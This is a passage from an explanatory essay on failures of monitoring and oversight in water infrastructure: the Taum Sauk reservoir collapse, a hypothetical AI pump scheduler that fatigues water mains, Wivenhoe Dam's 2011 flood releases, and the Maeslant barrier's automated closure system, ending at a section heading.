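The height of the probes mattered most. With one pump running, the water rose about 2 centimetres a minute, so at their original heights the probes would have stopped the pump with more than 20 centimetres to spare, even with the delay and the requirement that both be wet. FERC calculated that at the final heights, a single probe with a ten-second delay would have reduced the overflow by more than 9 centimetres but not prevented it. Tests after the collapse showed that both probes worked, so the backup had behaved as specified, but people had changed the specification in ways that left the dam unprotected.

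### Warnings in the autumn

On the morning of 25 September 2005, the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall. A worker who had gone up to the reservoir saw the overflow and phoned the remote operator, who checked with the plant's superintendent and started the generators to lower the level. This took perhaps half an hour. The water washed out gullies at the foot of the wall, which took five truckloads of gravel to repair, but the dam held. The backup probes gave no signal, so the correction depended on somebody happening to be there in daylight.

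Two days later the superintendent found the water about 10 centimetres from the top of the wall while the display showed the normal full level. Staff removed one sensor from the average because it disagreed with the other two, and added 12 centimetres to the reading. In early October they found the pipes bent. They understood the display was now showing a level lower than the true one, and on 7 October they lowered the stopping level by 60 centimetres.

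That was a sensible response to the error they knew about, but it assumed the pipes would not move further. Repairs required a diver, whom the company had trouble scheduling, and the work slipped to the following spring. Until then, staff checked the level by eye once a week.

Lowering the level also cost money. The superintendent told police investigators that people above and below him wanted to know why the plant was producing less electricity, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. Based on FERC's figures for the reservoir, the 60 centimetres held about 2.5% of the stored water. The superintendent had the authority to lower the level, and did, but each extra centimetre would have been harder to justify while the display looked normal. FERC did not learn of the waves or the loose pipes until after the collapse. Ameren,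 the parent company, said it had not considered the waves a reportable incident.

### The night of 13 December

Nobody was on duty at the plant at night, although the superintendent lived on the site. Operators at another hydroelectric plant ran the pumps remotely, under the direction of a dispatcher in St. Louis, and their screens showed the average of the remaining level sensors.

Pumping began at 22:33. At 23:20, with both pumps running, the displayed level fell by 46 centimetres within a minute, probably because more fasteners had come loose. Over the next 20 minutes it rose only 35 centimetres, when FERC would have expected about 90. The control system recorded the rate of rise but had no alarm for an implausible one. An operator could easily miss the dip, since the water rises about 15 metres in an ordinary night.

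One pump stopped automatically at about 04:40, and the remote operator stopped the other by hand at 05:15. In *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach FERC No. P-2277*, the report of an independent panel appointed by FERC, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) explain that staff in St. Louis had told the operator to stop just short of the automatic limit. Judging by the display, this was cautious, but water was already going over the wall.

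| | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Backup probes as designed | 30 and 24 cm below |
| Backup probes as found | 13 and 21 cm above |
| Displayed level when the last pump stopped | 100 cm below |
| Estimated true level at its peak | 19 to 25 cm above |

The water eroded the rock beneath the wall, and the dam gave way at about the time the last pump stopped. The breach grew to 200 metres wide, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. Peak flow was about 7,700 cubic metres a second, nine times what the plant's emergency plan had assumed. The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's home with his family inside and swept vehicles off a road. The family's three young children went to hospital in critical condition, but everyone survived. The flood also badly damaged the park's campground, which might have been full in summer. The lower reservoir, almost empty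 because its water had been pumped uphill, caught most of the flood. Ameren paid $40 million for the clean-up, according to Courthouse News, which also reported that Missouri's utility regulator blamed the company's failure to repair the instruments.

The remote operator logged abnormal readings at 05:38, when the reservoir was almost empty. Three minutes later a motorist called the emergency number about water on the road. The plant had scheduled its annual emergency drill for that day, and the dispatcher asked whether the call was part of it.

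The time available at Taum Sauk was roughly five and three-quarter hours, compared with 76 seconds in Spain, if the first usable sign that night was the drop at 23:20 and the water passed the lowest point of the wall about ten minutes before the last pump stopped. An operator could have stopped the pumps at any point in those hours, but had no signal that something was wrong.

### Pumps that save money and crack pipes

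In *AI Guardrails #1*, a position paper for the engineering consultancy West Yost, Bochman imagines a utility that lets an AI schedule its pumps to minimise energy costs. The utility saves $2 million in the first year. But the new pumping sequences also send pressure surges through the pipes, each within normal limits, that slowly fatigue the joints. In the second year a large main breaks, without any sensor failure or hacking, and the flood does $100 million of damage.

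This could happen if pump schedules can produce surges that ordinary telemetry misses, if those surges can break a pipe that would otherwise have lasted, and if a learned controller would have no reason to avoid them.

### Why a five-minute reading misses a surge

When a pump stops suddenly, the moving water has to slow down, and the change in pressure travels along the pipe as a wave. *Sensor placement for fault location identification in water networks* (2015) gives typical speeds of 600 to 1,500 metres a second. The size of the surge follows from a standard formula:

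*change in pressure = wave speed × change in water speed ÷ g*

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The result is in metres of water, the height of the column that the pressure would support. If the wave speed is 1,000 metres a second and the flow abruptly slows by 0.3 metres a second, the pressure changes by about 30 metres of water, which might take a pipe from 50 metres to 80.

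If the pipe is also 3 kilometres long, the wave reaches the far end and returns in 6 seconds, which we assume is how long the surge lasts. If telemetry takes one reading every 5 minutes, or 300 seconds, the chance that a reading falls within a particular surge is 6 ÷ 300, or 2%. With 12 surges a day, telemetry would record one about every four days. The reading would look like a stray value, and an alarm set at 90 metres would not sound.

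Storing averages would not help, because a rise of 30 metres for 6 seconds adds only 0.6 metres to a five-minute average. The operator would see a nearly flat line even though every average was correct.

### How small cycles add up

Metal can crack under repeated loads that are each far too small to break it, as a paper clip does after enough bending. Engineers often estimate this fatigue damage with Miner's rule:

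*damage = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …*

For each size of pressure swing, n is the number of swings of that size the pipe has been through, and N is the number that would break it on their own. The rule predicts failure when the total reaches 1.

Suppose a badly corroded pipe would break after 20,000 pressure swings of 30 metres. Larger swings do disproportionately more damage. *Pressure-induced fatigue failures in cast iron water supply pipes* (Jara-Arriagada and Stoianov, 2024) uses a curve for one type of cast iron in which the rate of crack growth rises with roughly the 6.8th power of the stress. On that curve, a 20% larger swing does about 3.5 times as much damage, so about 5,800 swings of 36 metres would break the same pipe. The schedules below are assumed, and every swing in them stays under the 90-metre alarm.

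| Schedule | Daily swings | Life used per year | Time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 of 30 m | 7% | 14 years |
| More switching | 12 of 30 m | 22% | 4.6 years |
| More switching, some larger surges | 4 of 30 m and 8 of 36 m | 58% | 1.7 years |

In the last row, the pipe undergoes 1,460 swings of 30 metres and 2,920 of 36 metres each year, and 1,460/20,000 + 2,920/5,800 is about 0.58. The pipe breaks in the second year, as in Bochman's scenario, although every reading was within bounds. An alarm that checks one reading at a time can't detect this damage, because the damage depends on how many swings came before.

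This argument depends heavily on the figure of 20,000. A sound pipe might survive these swings indefinitely, because cracks do not grow below a certain stress.

### How plausible is the scenario?

Pressure swings can plausibly cause fatigue damage in old pipes. Jara-Arriagada and Stoianov modelled corroded pipes made of cast iron, which still makes up a large share of many cities' networks. They found that typical corrosion can raise the stress in a pipe wall four to six times, and that pressure swings of more than 30 metres may be common, though not universal. In one of their examples, lowering both the average pressure and the swings by about 10 metres more than quadrupled a corroded pipe's remaining fatigue life. *Analysis of failure initiation in corroded cast iron pipes* (2019) also identified pressure surges and soil corrosion as key contributors to severe fatigue damage.

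These findings come from models, but there is also laboratory evidence. In *Experimental Investigation of the Fatigue Strength and Leakage Failure Mode*, John, Boxall and colleagues (2025) repeatedly loaded corroded cast iron pipes and found that sharp corrosion pits reduced their fatigue strength by a factor of up to 5.4. It is still hard to predict when a particular buried pipe will fail. Kleiner and Rajani (2011) advise treating fatigue calculations more as a guide than as precise answers, and list heavy traffic as another source of fluctuating stress. After a break, a utility would struggle to prove that the pump schedule was to blame.

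Bochman's scenario goes further than this research in some respects. In his version the joints fail, while these studies looked mainly at corroded pipe walls. Engineers were discussing pressure fatigue in water mains long before anyone proposed running pumps with AI, though he calls the failure mode novel. A break in the second year requires either a pipe that was already weak or a large increase in damaging surges. His scenario is best read as a warning about old networks, where a new schedule could use up what little life some pipes have left.

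His paper is about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, whereas research on learned pump control mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. What the score omits therefore matters a great deal. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for such programs, includes a town's water network, where the score rewards meeting demand and penalises the risk of overflowing tanks but does not account for pressure surges.

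The simulator also leaves out surges. *Gym4ReaL* relies on Epanet, a standard program that calculates each new state of the network as though the water had already settled. To study surges, *Real-time Pipe Burst Localization in Water Distribution Networks Using Change Point Detection* (2024) had to use a separate program that simulates what happens between settled states. A controller that trains only on settled states never encounters a surge, so it cannot learn to avoid one.

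*The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022), which released a simulator and data from a real water system, does address equipment wear by requiring schedules to avoid frequent switching. This should also indirectly reduce surges. None of these papers reports a learned controller breaking a pipe, and an engineer using a spreadsheet could write an equally damaging schedule. But an engineer who knows the network may remember that one old main shakes whenever a certain pump stops, while a controller can account for this only if someone has put it into the data, the simulator or the rules.

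### Independent sensors and plausibility checks

Taum Sauk had three level sensors and two backup probes, so adding more of the same kind would not have helped much. A second measurement is useful only if its causes of failure differ from those of the first, so it needs a different mounting and preferably a different physical principle.

One existing candidate was a pressure gauge in the power station, at the bottom of the water tunnel, which could indicate the reservoir's level when the water was still. While the pumps ran, its reading needed a correction for the moving water. It was also less precise than the reservoir sensors because its range was almost four times as wide. If it was accurate to 0.25% of its range, as they were, it could be wrong by about 70 centimetres. That is too imprecise for filling a reservoir to within 30 centimetres of the top, but precise enough to reveal an error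 of 1.2 metres. A comparison in FERC's report, made after the collapse, shows the gap between the two instruments' readings widening on 2 and 13 December. The gap had also drifted with the seasons, so an alarm based on it would have needed adjusting.

Extra sensors bring false alarms, which is how the backup probes lost much of their value. If each probe fails to respond once in 100 times, independently of the others, a system in which either of two probes can stop the pumps fails once in 10,000 times. A system that needs both to respond fails about once in 50. Adding a third probe and requiring any two to agree reduces this to about 3 in 10,000, and one false signal still can't stop the pumps. One more probe would therefore have dealt with the false alarms. It would not have helped if all three had been installed above the lowest point of the wall, because the water would have overflowed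 before reaching them.

The cheapest remedy was an alarm for when the displayed level rose too slowly. It needed no new hardware, because the computer already had data on whether the pumps were running and how fast the level should rise. FERC found that with both pumps on, the level normally took between 5.5 and 8 minutes to rise 30 centimetres. After the drop on 13 December, it took about 17 minutes. Two days earlier, the displayed level had risen by only 5 centimetres in 20 minutes. An alarm set at, say, twice the normal time would have sounded on both occasions and should have produced few false alarms. It would not have shown the operator where the water was, but it would have given grounds for stopping the pumps until someone could go and look.

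### Looking at the equipment

At Taum Sauk, visual checks of the water level worked whenever someone made them near the top of a fill. Weekly checks were too infrequent because the pipes could shift within a minute, so AmerenUE needed either someone at the reservoir at the end of each night's pumping or a much lower stopping level. The pipes were still moving, and stopping 30 centimetres lower would have kept the water only just below the top of the wall that morning.

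Inspecting a water main is harder because it is underground. Leaks can give some warning. In their 2025 experiments, John and colleagues found that pipes under repeated internal pressure leaked before they burst, although pipes under repeated bending did not. *Fatigue and leakage behaviour of corroded cast iron pipes* (John, Boxall, Collins and two co-authors, 2026) reports tests of more pit shapes under both kinds of load. Small cracks could close again and stop leaking, even at high pressure, so a leak survey that finds nothing does not prove that a pipe is sound. John and colleagues think that measuring the shape of corrosion pits would make assessments more accurate, but this requires getting an instrument to the pipe, which is expensive across a whole network and more realistic for a few large mains whose failure would flood a neighbourhood.

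### Fast loggers and limits on the controller

Specialised loggers can record pressure 100 times a second or more. They produce at least 30,000 readings in the five minutes between ordinary telemetry readings, so a utility also needs software to filter out noise and count the pressure swings. It doesn't need these loggers everywhere. Recording for a few weeks before and after a new schedule starts would show whether surges had become larger or more frequent, long before a pipe broke. The loggers measure the load on a pipe but don't detect cracks, so someone still has to judge how much more an old pipe can withstand.

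Engineers can also write limits into the controller's objective, for example by adding a penalty for every pump start or stop, though this gives up some of the savings. On Bochman's figures, saving $2 million a year is worthwhile only if it adds less than two percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100 million break, so a utility with fragile mains could reasonably give up much of the savings. Limits can also conflict with other goals. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* notes that the water in tanks must be exchanged to keep it fresh, so the pumps can't be left alone for too long.

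A cap on the number of switches is a crude limit, because a controller might switch half as often but stop several pumps at once. If that made each surge 20% larger, the damage would rise by about 70% under the relationship used above, despite the lower count. A limit on how quickly the flow may change would be better. In the 3-kilometre pipe, slowing the water over much more than 6 seconds produces a smaller surge, because returning waves cancel part of it. Some pumps would need new drives or valves for this, and engineers would have to set the limit separately for each part of the network, using a simulator that includes surges.

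## Wivenhoe Dam, 2011: engineers bound by an operating manual

Wivenhoe Dam stands on the Brisbane River, upstream of the Australian cities of Ipswich and Brisbane. In January 2011 four engineers decided how much water to release through its gates, under rules set out in a written manual. No AI was involved. The engineers had river gauges, weather forecasts and several days, whereas the operators at Taum Sauk had no signal and those in Spain had no time. Of the five conditions for a correction, authority was the most in doubt, because it was unclear how far the manual let the engineers use their own judgement. Investigators and courts argued about this for the next ten years.

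### One dam with two purposes

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water for south-east Queensland and also holds back floods. The New South Wales Court of Appeal explained in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) that these purposes conflict, because the dam should be full to supply water but empty to hold back floods. The compromise is a "full supply level" of 67 metres, with drinking water stored below it and the space above it kept for floods.

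The dam could hold water up to 80 metres, but at 75.7 metres the lake would start to wash away the first of three fuse plugs, which are sections of embankment built to erode before the main dam fails. About 1,900 cubic metres a second would then pour out, and nobody could stop it until the lake fell back to 67 metres. In practice the engineers had about 1,160 million cubic metres of flood storage.

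Only half of the river's catchment lies above the dam. Two large tributaries, Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, join the river below the dam, which can't hold back their water. Released water takes about 16 hours to reach Moggill, the last gauge before the urban areas. According to the manual, the river could carry at most 4,000 cubic metres a second at Moggill without damaging those areas.

Suppose the engineers release 3,000 cubic metres a second because forecasters expect heavy rain. In a day this frees 259 million cubic metres, or 22% of the flood storage. But if the rain falls downstream of the dam and the tributaries add 1,500 cubic metres a second, the river carries 4,500 and the early release has helped to flood the city. Closing the gates would not bring back the water already released.

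Waiting to release more water is also dangerous, because once the flood storage is full the engineers must let out almost everything that comes in, even if the tributaries are at their highest. If 8,000 cubic metres a second flow in and only 3,000 flow out, the lake gains 18 million cubic metres an hour, which would fill the whole flood storage in about 64 hours.

### What the manual required

The manual's seventh revision, dated November 2009, was in force, and the flood engineers had drafted it. It listed five objectives in order of importance: keep the dam from failing, protect urban areas, limit disruption to rural life, finish the flood with a full water supply, and limit harm to plants and animals along the river. The engineers chose among four strategies based mainly on how high they predicted the lake would rise.

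| Strategy | Predicted peak level | Main priority | Upper limit on flow (cubic metres a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 m | Keeping rural bridges open | 1,900 released from the dam |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Moving from bridges to urban areas | The river's natural peak, up to 3,500 at Lowood, below the dam, and 4,000 at Moggill |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Protecting urban areas | 4,000 at Moggill |
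| W4 | Above 74 m | Protecting the dam | None |

Under strategy W1, the engineers let the bridges flood one at a time as the flow increased. The lowest flooded at 50 cubic metres a second, and the two highest at about 1,900 and 2,000.

The manual left much to the engineers' judgment. It set maximum flows but no minimum releases, so moving to a higher strategy allowed the engineers to release more water but did not require them to. They still had to consider the less important objectives, and had to decide how far ahead to look and how much weight to give a forecast. At the Maeslant barrier in the Netherlands, by contrast, a computer makes the decision.

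There was also a procedure for departing from the manual. The senior engineer had to try to contact the chairperson of Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dam, and the head of a state department. Nobody used this procedure in January 2011, although the possibility came up.

Under Queensland law, a dam owner or employee who followed the operating manual honestly and without negligence was not liable for damages, and the State was liable instead.

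### Six days in January

The engineers declared the last of three December floods over on 2 January, with the lake at 67.1 metres. They declared a new one on the morning of 6 January and first opened a gate on the afternoon of 7 January. The figures below come from the appeal judgment.

| Time | Lake level (m) | Inflow (cubic metres a second) | Release (cubic metres a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January, 11:00 | 67.81 | 2,225 | 50 |
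| 8 January, 11:00 | 68.59 | 1,399 | 1,085 |
| 9 January, 11:00 | 68.54 | 1,646 | 1,332 |
| 10 January, 11:00 | 71.95 | 8,059 | 2,044 |
| 11 January, 10:00 | 74.10 | 9,606 | 3,533 |
| 11 January, 19:00 | 74.97 | 6,876 | 7,464 |

For most of the weekend of 8 and 9 January, the engineers kept the two highest bridges open by limiting releases to around 1,300 cubic metres a second, although the lake had already passed 68.5 metres. All four discussed the plan on Sunday afternoon and kept to it. By that evening they were preparing larger releases.

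Jerrard (2012), in *Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material*, recounts that Brisbane City Council told the engineers early on Monday that the safe limit at Moggill was below the manual's figure of 4,000. The engineers kept the flow there under 3,500 until 14:30, when the rising lake forced them to release more.

On Tuesday at 08:00 the engineers moved to W4. Inflow peaked at more than 11,500 cubic metres a second that afternoon. Some of the rain fell directly on the lake, where there were no gauges, and the senior engineer later estimated that 610 millimetres fell there in nine hours. The lake stopped rising 73 centimetres short of the first fuse plug. At Moggill the river peaked at about 10,700 cubic metres a second on 12 January, and between 39% and 51% of that flow came from the dam, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019).

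### Forecast rain or fallen rain

The engineers told a later inquiry that they rarely used predicted rainfall to choose a strategy because they considered the Bureau of Meteorology's forecasts unreliable. Measurements of rain that has already fallen are more reliable, but that rain reaches the lake within about 15 hours, which leaves little time to make room for it. A four-day forecast gives much more warning but is wrong more often.

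The forecasts that month varied in accuracy. On 3 January the four-day forecast was 75 to 150 millimetres for the catchment above the dam, and the rainfall was within that range. The forecast for the four days from the night of 6 January was 50 to 150 millimetres, but more than 250 fell in every part of the catchment. An engineer who trusted the forecast on 7 January would have had reason to release more water, but would have expected far less rain than fell. Michael Manton, a meteorologist who gave evidence in court, thought such forecasts too unreliable to play a significant part in decisions about releases, though he accepted that the engineers should have taken them into account.

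The manual instructed engineers to base their predictions on "the best forecast rainfall and stream flow information available at the time". The trial judge and the appeal judges all read this as requiring engineers to consider forecasts, including the four-day ones. The engineers still had to judge how much weight to give them. Seqwater won its appeal despite losing on this point.

### An account written afterwards

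Queensland set up a Floods Commission of Inquiry within days of the flood. In March 2011 the engineers produced the official flood report, which described an orderly change from W1 straight to W3 at 08:00 on 8 January. Experts who reviewed the dam's operation for Seqwater found that the engineers had followed the manual, apart from possible minor deviations. The inquiry's interim report adopted the engineers' timeline.

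In January 2012, *The Australian* newspaper reported on documents that contradicted it. Seqwater called reports that it had breached the manual "inaccurate and unfounded", according to Water Power Magazine, but the inquiry reopened its hearings for ten days.

None of the logs and situation reports that the inquiry examined mentioned W3. The log entry for Sunday's conference described the dam as operating at the top end of W1 and the bottom end of W2. Documents that the engineers helped to prepare over the next few weeks disagreed with one another:

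| Document | Start of W2 | Start of W3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the manual, 15 January | 8 January, 08:00 | 8 January, 18:00 |
| Strategy log, 15 January | 9 January, 15:30 | 9 January, between 19:15 and 21:04 |
| Briefing for ministers, 16 January | 9 January, by 19:00 | 10 January, by 06:30 |
| Official report, 2 March | Not used | 8 January, 08:00 |

Even a perfect record of the gate settings would not have shown whether the engineers were putting bridges first, under W1, or urban areas first, under W3. Until Monday morning the releases stayed below 1,900 cubic metres a second, the maximum for W1. W3 had no minimum, so the same releases were consistent with either strategy.

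The inquiry concluded that W3 had actually begun at about 19:00 on 9 January. It believed the March report's main author had assumed that the engineers complied with the manual, then worked backwards to the changes of strategy that compliance would have required. It found the report misleading and thought one could infer that three of the engineers had jointly concealed how they produced it. The inquiry referred the three to the Crime and Misconduct Commission, which asked Jerrard, a retired appeal judge, to examine the evidence.

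Jerrard found an innocent explanation in the manual, which contradicted itself. According to a flowchart on page 23, W2 applied if the flow was likely to stay below 3,500 at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill, as it was on 8 January. The definition of W2 on page 27 also required the flow to stay below the river's natural peak, its peak without water from the dam. At Lowood that peak was about 530, and the dam alone was already releasing more than 900. An engineer could therefore have chosen W2 from the flowchart, or W3 from the definition, which ruled W2 out.

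Even Seqwater's reviewers had disagreed about strategy W2. One thought it was predictable that W2 would be irrelevant, and another could not see why the engineers had skipped it.

Jerrard thought the contradiction could explain all of the engineers' inconsistent accounts. He believed they had managed the dam more chaotically than the March report suggested, paying little or no attention to the numbered strategies but due attention to the objectives behind them. He found no evidence of a crime or official misconduct and advised against further action. The Crime and Misconduct Commission announced the end of the matter and published his advice in *CMC finalises examination Wivenhoe Dam engineers conduct*.

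The March report was still a poor record of how the engineers had made their decisions, since its author inferred the strategies from lake levels and flows weeks later. But a person can do that honestly, especially if they believe they followed the rules and are trying to work out which rule applied. The inquiry recommended that engineers record their reasons for key decisions and name the current strategy in every situation report.

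### Two courts and two standards

The owner of a flooded sporting goods store led a class action on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses against Seqwater, the State of Queensland and SunWater, a company that provided flood management services. Each defendant employed at least one of the four engineers. The claimants sued in New South Wales, where the courts applied Queensland law to liability.

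The claimants won in November 2019, when the Supreme Court of New South Wales gave a judgment of more than 1,500 pages in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). The judge found that the engineers had neglected forecasts and put bridges ahead of urban areas, which forced them to make large releases on 11 January. He regarded these as systematic failures to apply a manual the engineers had drafted, rather than reasonable mistakes made under pressure. He relied on simulations of how a competent engineer would have run the dam, produced by Dr Christensen, an engineer who gave evidence for the claimants.

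The court assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the State. Barry Nilsson's *Court finds dam operators liable for causing the Brisbane floods* reported that the State decided not to appeal. The State and SunWater settled with the claimants before the appeal hearing. Only Seqwater continued with its appeal, and in September 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside the finding against it.

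Part of the appeal concerned how to predict the lake's peak. The trial judge had held that engineers must choose a strategy as if they would release no water. He reasoned that the argument would otherwise be circular, because planned releases would determine the predicted level, which would determine the strategy, which would limit the releases.

The appeal judges answered with the example of a lake at 68 metres, with 500 cubic metres a second flowing both in and out for four days. The level would stay the same, but the no-release assumption would add about 172 million cubic metres to the predicted volume, and the engineers would have to leave strategy W1 even though no urban area was in danger. The judges accepted some circularity because engineers repeat the prediction throughout a flood. Christensen's simulations had all used the no-release assumption, so most of the findings of negligence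 no longer had a basis.

The appeal judges also held that section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act protected Seqwater, whereas the trial judge had applied the ordinary test of reasonable care. Section 36 makes a public authority liable only for conduct so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable, so even a careless decision might not lead to liability. No witness had said what other dam operators would have thought of the engineers' conduct, and four experienced engineers had agreed on it.

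### The risks of following and of departing

The Seqwater engineer on duty on Sunday 9 January accepted in court that by 11:00 the only reasonable decision was to release more water, and the judges took this to reflect what he knew at the time. But the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater, had set the strategy, and a conference was due that afternoon. The appeal judges thought it unrealistic to expect the duty engineer to flood the main bridges on his own initiative, and did not hold Seqwater liable for his delay.

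Following the manual gave an engineer limited legal protection, since negligence was not covered and the manual's contradictions made it hard to know how to comply. Departing from the manual put that protection at risk, but neither court treated a departure as negligent in itself. The practical risks were also unequal. Releasing water early would certainly cut off the bridges, with no benefit if the rain then missed the catchment, while waiting only raised the chance of a flood that might never come.

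A cautious departure from the manual would have achieved little. Releasing 2,000 cubic metres a second instead of 1,300 for 35 hours from 08:00 on Saturday would have freed 88 million cubic metres, about 8% of the flood storage. Tuesday's peak inflow would have filled that in less than two and a half hours. Releasing 3,000 would have freed about 18%, but the engineers would have had to justify it while the lake was barely rising.

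The appeal judges warned against hindsight because, for most of that weekend, it was not clear that any urban area would flood. Later modelling showed that the tributaries alone would have taken the river past 5,000 cubic metres per second at Moggill, and that it would still have reached about 8,300 in the simulations that began on 8 January. These results can't excuse the engineers either, because they did not know on Saturday that some flooding was unavoidable.

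### Changes to the manual

The inquiry recommended that Seqwater use technical writers and a legal review to produce a clearer manual. The state also studied other ways of operating the dams, and in November 2014 the twelfth revision of the manual adopted the Alternative Urban 3 strategy, according to the Queensland Government's *Flood mitigation studies and dam reviews*.

The argument about forecasts continued. *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe Dam*, which compares the manual's seventh and eleventh revisions, identifies the main issue as whether the best available rainfall forecast should guide releases. It calls for further work to put the principles of risk management back into the manual.

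## The Maeslant storm surge barrier: a computer decides and people stand by

The designers of the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam gave the decision to close it to a computer program, whereas the engineers at Wivenhoe Dam had to interpret a manual that left much to their discretion. The program, BOS (short for the Dutch for "decision and support system"), also directs the closure. It follows rules that engineers wrote in the 1990s and does not learn from data, so it is not AI in the modern sense. A team watches every storm closure and can step in, so this is a human-on-the-loop system. Unusually, the barrier's owner has tried to calculate how much the team helps.

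### How the barrier closes

The barrier stands in the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. Its two hollow gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, normally rest in docks on the banks so that ships can pass. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for waterways and flood defences, runs the barrier. According to the agency's *Maeslant Barrier*, the gates close automatically when the forecast water level is more than 3.00 metres above NAP (the Dutch reference height, roughly mean sea level) at Rotterdam, or more than 2.90 metres above it at Dordrecht, further inland.

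Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues explain in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods to the design* that BOS collects readings from weather and water stations, simulates the coming flood and applies its decision rules to the result. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported after a visit that BOS repeats the calculation every ten minutes and forecasts 24 hours ahead.

If the forecast water level is high enough, BOS calls in the team and sends the port a warning and a request to stop ship traffic. BOS floods the docks until the gates float, opens the dock doors, and starts the motors that push the gates into the channel. Water then fills the gates and they sink to the riverbed. After the storm, pumps empty them and they float back to their docks.

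When the barrier closes depends on the flow of the Rhine, because a closed barrier also traps river water. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure* (Waasdorp, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes two kinds of closure. If the river carries less than 6,000 cubic metres a second, the barrier can stay open until the sea reaches 2 metres above NAP. If it carries more, the barrier closes earlier, when the tide turns, which leaves more room behind it for river water.

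Before flooding the docks, BOS sends a message to the harbour control centre. If no reply comes within a set time, it issues a warning and continues. Goorden and colleagues at first assumed that BOS needed a reply before continuing, but experts on the system corrected them.

### The cost of each mistake

A needless closure stops traffic to one of the world's busiest ports. Before the storm of November 2007, the port expected to suspend shipping for 21 hours, which would affect about 60 ships, according to Mail & Guardian's *Netherlands on full alert as big storm approaches* (2007). CGI, the IT company that maintains BOS, puts the cost of restricting shipping at millions of euros. If the gates fail to reopen, the river could also flood.

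Failing to close in a severe storm is far worse, since about two million people live behind the barrier. Mooyaart (2025) calculated in the doctoral thesis *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* that failure to close accounts for more than 70% of Rotterdam's expected flood frequency. The rest comes from the barrier collapsing or from water rising too high behind the closed barrier.

The threshold is a compromise between preventing floods and keeping the port open. Engineers set it below the level at which the inland dikes would fail, to leave room for forecast errors, river water and local wind. Lowering it would leave more room but close the port more often.

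### Why the designers removed people from the decision

The original requirement was that no more than 1 closure in 1,000 should fail. Mooyaart traces the fully automatic procedure to this requirement, because the contractor wanted to avoid failures due to human error. Under a stricter target, the decision system was to leave the barrier wrongly open or wrongly closed less than once in 100,000 times. Engineers classified BOS at safety integrity level 4, the highest in the IEC 61508 standard. For equipment that operates only rarely, that level means fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 demands.

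Goorden and colleagues write that an analysis during the design showed that human decisions in critical situations undermined reliability, but they give no error rate. CGI's web page about the project includes the often quoted rate of one human error in 1,000 decisions. CGI calls the rate scientifically proven but cites no study, so it is best treated as a contractor's claim. It is also hard to believe that a single rate applies to every decision. Someone with a day's notice and a forecast of 4 metres would almost never leave the barrier open by mistake, but a forecast of 3 metres is much harder to judge.

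The designers' argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. If the barrier may fail only once in 1,000 closures and the person deciding is wrong once in 1,000, human error uses up the entire allowance for failure, leaving none for faulty pumps, motors or power supplies. Even a person five times more reliable would use up a fifth of the allowance.

It is less certain that BOS reached its own target. CGI reports a reliability above 99.995% per operation, which means only that fewer than 1 in 20,000 operations fail. The company says that proving the required reliability by testing would take at least 2,000 years. The developers therefore relied partly on formal methods, which describe software mathematically so that engineers can check its behaviour by proof or exhaustive search. But according to Goorden and colleagues, the developers did not apply these methods to the module that contains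 the decision rules, and described those rules only in ordinary text. Even if they had applied them, formal methods could have shown only that the program used the 3.00-metre threshold correctly, not that the threshold was right.

### A barrier less reliable than planned

Soon after the barrier opened in 1997, experts at Rijkswaterstaat doubted that it met the reliability requirement. A new analysis in 2003 put the chance of failure at about 1 in 10 per closure, a hundred times higher than planned.

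Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the gap. The designers had estimated one failure probability for all the software, whereas the new analysis estimated one for each task, and even the lowest of these was higher than the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a high-standard safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. Most of the difference therefore came from how the analysts judged the barrier and the people running it, rather than from failed closures.

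Rijkswaterstaat concluded that the barrier could not achieve a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A study found that allowing 1 failure in 100 would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike, and the agency adopted that limit, which is now law. To meet the limit, Rijkswaterstaat began planning maintenance according to risk. It also formally counted on staff to repair faults during a closure, about a decade after the designers had removed people to make the barrier more reliable.

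The original argument is also weaker under today's limit, because a person who decided wrongly once in 1,000 times would use up only a tenth of it.

### What the team is there to do

Almost 20 people were on site for the 2007 closure, according to H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007). They formed three teams, one each for water, technology and decisions. BOS calls them in at a forecast of 2.60 metres, well before it would close the barrier. A guide told Computable that no button simply closes the barrier, but technicians can switch the equipment to manual control.

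According to *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official report on the December 2023 storm (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the team must intervene if BOS breaks down or seems about to make a wrong decision. To judge whether a decision is wrong, the team can consult an information page that Rijkswaterstaat keeps for it. The page links to the BOS models, to probabilities from a set of varied weather forecasts, and to predicted water levels with the barrier open and closed. The probabilities and predicted water levels probably rely on some of the same weather data as BOS, so they could be wrong at the same time as BOS.

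A procurement notice on the European Union's tenders site, TED (2023), states that the barrier's team makes an important contribution to meeting the legal limit on failures.

### Adding human repairs to the calculation

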